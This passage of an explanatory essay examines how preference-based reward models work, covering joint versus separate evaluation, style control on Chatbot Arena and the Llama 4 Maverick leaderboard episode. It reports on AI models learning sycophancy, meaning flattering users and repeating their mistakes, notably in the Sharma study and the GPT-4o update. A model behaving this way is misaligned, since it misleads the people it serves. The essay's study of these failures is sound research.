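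Adding 10 points to both scores changes none of these numbers, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The scores therefore have no natural zero. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes them add up to zero by convention.

Suppose two answers about bathroom mould both recommend mixing bleach with vinegar, and 75% of raters prefer the clearer one. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit those choices, and so do −3.9 and −5. The choices don't show that both answers are dangerous. If raters also compared them with a safe answer and recognised the danger, the model could learn that both are worse than the safe one, but not whether the safe one is any good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a reward score isn't the probability that an answer is correct. A developer who needs that probability has to calibrate the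 scores separately.

The formula also gives an answer the same score regardless of what it is compared with, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the formula's limitations. Joint-separate reversals make this a problem because the reward model scores each answer alone, but its weights come from the choices of people who saw two answers side by side. Single scores also can't represent the cycles described earlier. If all three preferences in a cycle are equally strong, the formula fits them best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts a 50% chance of either answer being chosen in each comparison.

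### An example with length

The following numbers are invented. Suppose raters judge answers on substance and length, and each extra 100 words is worth 0.6 points when they compare two answers but only 0.1 points when they read one alone. Five more assumptions keep the arithmetic simple:

- Extra words add no substance.
- The reward model learns the raters' weights exactly.
- Answers start at 200 words.
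- Training subtracts a penalty for moving away from that length, equal to 0.1 × (extra hundreds of words)².
- Users read one answer at a time and value it as raters do in separate evaluation.

In joint evaluation, raters choose the longer of two equally good answers about 65% of the time if it has 100 more words, so the reward model learns a weight of 0.6. If n is the number of extra hundreds of words, training maximises 0.6n − 0.1n², which peaks at n = 3. With the separate weight, it would maximise 0.1n − 0.1n², which peaks at n = 0.5. The results are:

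| | Trained on joint weights | Trained on separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Length after training | 500 words | 250 words |
| Gain in reward score, before the penalty | 1.8 points | 0.05 points |
| Gain for a user who reads one answer | 0.3 points | 0.05 points |

Raters comparing the 500-word answer with the original would choose the new one 86% of the time, so the developer would see a big improvement. But the user's gain is only a sixth of the increase in reward score. If reading each extra 100 words takes time worth 0.2 points to her, she ends up 0.3 points worse off. The developer has built distinction bias into the product, because a difference that mattered to raters comparing the answers hardly matters to the user.

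The first assumption matters most. If the extra words contain the warning about mixing cleaning products, the user benefits from them even though she wouldn't have noticed their absence, and the joint weights are better for her. The example also assumes that comparison gives length more weight. That is plausible for long answers, but Bansal and colleagues found no preference for length among the short answers they studied.

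### Adding scores to comparisons

One possible remedy is to train on both kinds of feedback. If s_A and s_B are ratings of the two answers judged separately, a developer could minimise

−ln P(chosen beats rejected) + λ[(r_A − s_A)² + (r_B − s_B)²]

The comparison determines the gap between the scores, and the ratings determine how high or low the scores are overall. If raters who know some chemistry give both vinegar answers 1 out of 10, the model can learn that both are bad. The number λ sets how much the ratings count.

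Combining the two kinds of feedback is difficult when they disagree. In the earlier example about mould, A had the safety warning and led by 1 point in joint evaluation, while B was friendlier and led by 0.5 points in separate evaluation. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, 73% of raters pick A. Minimising the combined loss then puts A ahead if λ is below about 0.46 and B ahead if it is higher. The combined loss doesn't show which format was right, so the developer needs some other reason for choosing λ.

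Some datasets already contain scores. In PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and AI systems, users score answers from 1 to 100. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses the difference between two scores to measure how strongly someone preferred one answer, which a choice alone doesn't record. Researchers have also built preference pairs from separate scores in two other datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that these pairs often conflicted with the verdicts of a reward model specialised in preferences. It treats the scores as the likely source of error, but the conflict alone can't show whether the scores or the reward model's verdicts are wrong.

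Changing a reward model's mathematics doesn't necessarily change the evaluation mode. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses a model that predicts each answer's chance of winning regardless of the answer it was compared with. This resembles pointwise scoring, but the wins and losses still come from comparisons, and an answer can win 90% of the time because the other answers were terrible. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a framework in which each answer has a distribution of possible scores. The distribution could help represent uncertainty about an answer's quality, but if it were learned only from choices, it would still reflect what people valued in comparisons.

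### What do people reward when they choose?

Researchers have paid particular attention to sycophancy, which is when a model seeks a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with her mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these features to predict the crowdworkers' choices.

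The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, making them about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a win, though not always the best. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

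Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually beat the persuasive answer, but they lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The comparison with bare corrections wasn't very fair. People had written those corrections without supporting detail, while each persuasive answer was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The persuasive answers may have won as much because they were polished as because they agreed with the misconception.

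The effect on trained models was mixed too. When the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less swayed by users' stated beliefs and repeated fewer of their mistakes. But during reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what they liked. It was already sycophantic before that stage, so choices between answers probably weren't the only cause of its sycophancy.

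Agreement isn't always a fault, and a newer analysis makes that distinction. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how far answers agreed with users and whether users' claims were valid. They examined HH-RLHF, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries compare four answers at a time. The first three columns of figures show how often the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the rejected one. The gap is the first minus the third:

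| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

People leaned towards agreeable answers in all three datasets, but only weakly in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was reasonable. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But the 23.4-point gap for Chatbot Arena in the last column is worrying, because those users needed correcting.

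All three datasets record joint evaluations, so evaluation mode alone can't explain why they differ so much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that it matters who the annotators are, which examples they see and what they are asked to judge. A Chatbot Arena voter picks the answer she likes, while someone in a study about diverse values may think harder about whether an answer is right. The datasets don't show what the same people would have rewarded if they had seen one answer at a time.

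*ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Two-thirds of the requests came from PRISM, where people give scores, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on forcing people to choose, although PRISM's raters may still have had other answers in view while scoring.

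The evidence on length is less dramatic than the invented example. In the data analysed by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. Politeness hardly differed. But an average can hide strong opposing preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 31% of annotators' explanations for their choices mentioned how long or detailed an answer was, which includes praise for both concise and thorough answers. About half of all explanations mentioned correctness.

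### Correcting a leaderboard for style

Length and formatting had a clearer effect on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula. If β is a model's strength, ℓ the length of its answer and γ the effect of length, the simplest version is

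ln(odds that A wins) = (β_A − β_B) + γ·(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)/(ℓ_A + ℓ_B)

Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra words count for more when both answers are short. The length term is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 words but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. If γ were 1.5 (an invented value), a model would win 62% of votes against an equally strong rival whose answers were half as long. The published version also included headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect.

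With these corrections, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. When LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published the new rankings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on difficult prompts.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, for instance because they explain their reasoning. Correcting for length would then take away credit that a model deserved. The correction also removes the entire effect that length is estimated to have on people comparing two answers. A ranking for people who read one answer at a time should keep whatever value length has for them, but that value can't be estimated from side-by-side votes.

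In April 2025, Meta gave the site's operators a stronger reason to worry about style. Its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, went straight to second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison pointed out in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025) that the model on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version", different from the one Meta had released. The operators published more than 2,000 of its contests and changed their rules. In a statement reproduced by Willison, they said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference.

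The Decoder (2025) reported that the published answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Mark Zuckerberg later said in an interview, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta had found it relatively easy to tune a version that could rank near the top. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the site hadn't expressly forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

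The episode resembles the experiment in which researchers raised weak models' ranks by making their answers more assertive, but here real people voted. It is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win comparisons, but weaker evidence that comparison exaggerated the style's appeal, because people who saw only one answer might have liked the emoticons just as much.

LMArena later extended the correction to emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, rating tone on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. With these adjustments, the experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 fell on its leaderboard, and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's rival leaderboard adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025).

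Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* also records less obvious problems. In August 2025, Arena made the ranking without style control the default for search because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into side-by-side comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added both biases to its ranking formula, as it had done with length.

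Since June 2026, a dedicated leaderboard for AI agents has used signals such as whether users download a file, express disapproval or try again. Many of these signals are reactions to one system's work, so they are closer to separate evaluation than a side-by-side vote is.

### Was comparison to blame for the GPT-4o update?

Feedback on single answers can go wrong too. Later in April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy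 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A user who presses one of these buttons is judging a single answer, although she may remember earlier ones. More feedback of this kind increased sycophancy, which suggests that comparisons aren't its only source. The evaluability hypothesis suggests why judging answers singly might increase it. A user can tell immediately that an answer is warm and takes her side, but she may not know that it is wrong, and she has no better answer to compare it with.

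The case is weaker because OpenAI's update changed more than the feedback. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. Memory is a plausible cause, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it doesn't report how sycophantic the model was with only one of them.

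OpenAI also does not describe the primary reward signal. If it came from a reward model trained on comparisons, then comparisons had been restraining sycophancy, and feedback on single answers undid some of that. If it came mainly from accuracy checks or written rules, the episode is little evidence about the effect of comparisons.

The people giving the feedback also differed. ChatGPT users who rate a flattering answer are the ones being flattered, and they choose whether to give feedback at all. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study judged replies to someone else's misconceptions. Even if thumbs ratings turned out to reward agreement more than crowdworkers' choices do, the reason could be who was judging rather than how many answers they saw.

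Side-by-side comparison didn't prevent the mistake either. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It doesn't report the comparison results separately, but the overall results were positive enough for it to go ahead. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then, and afterwards it began adding one to its pre-release checks.
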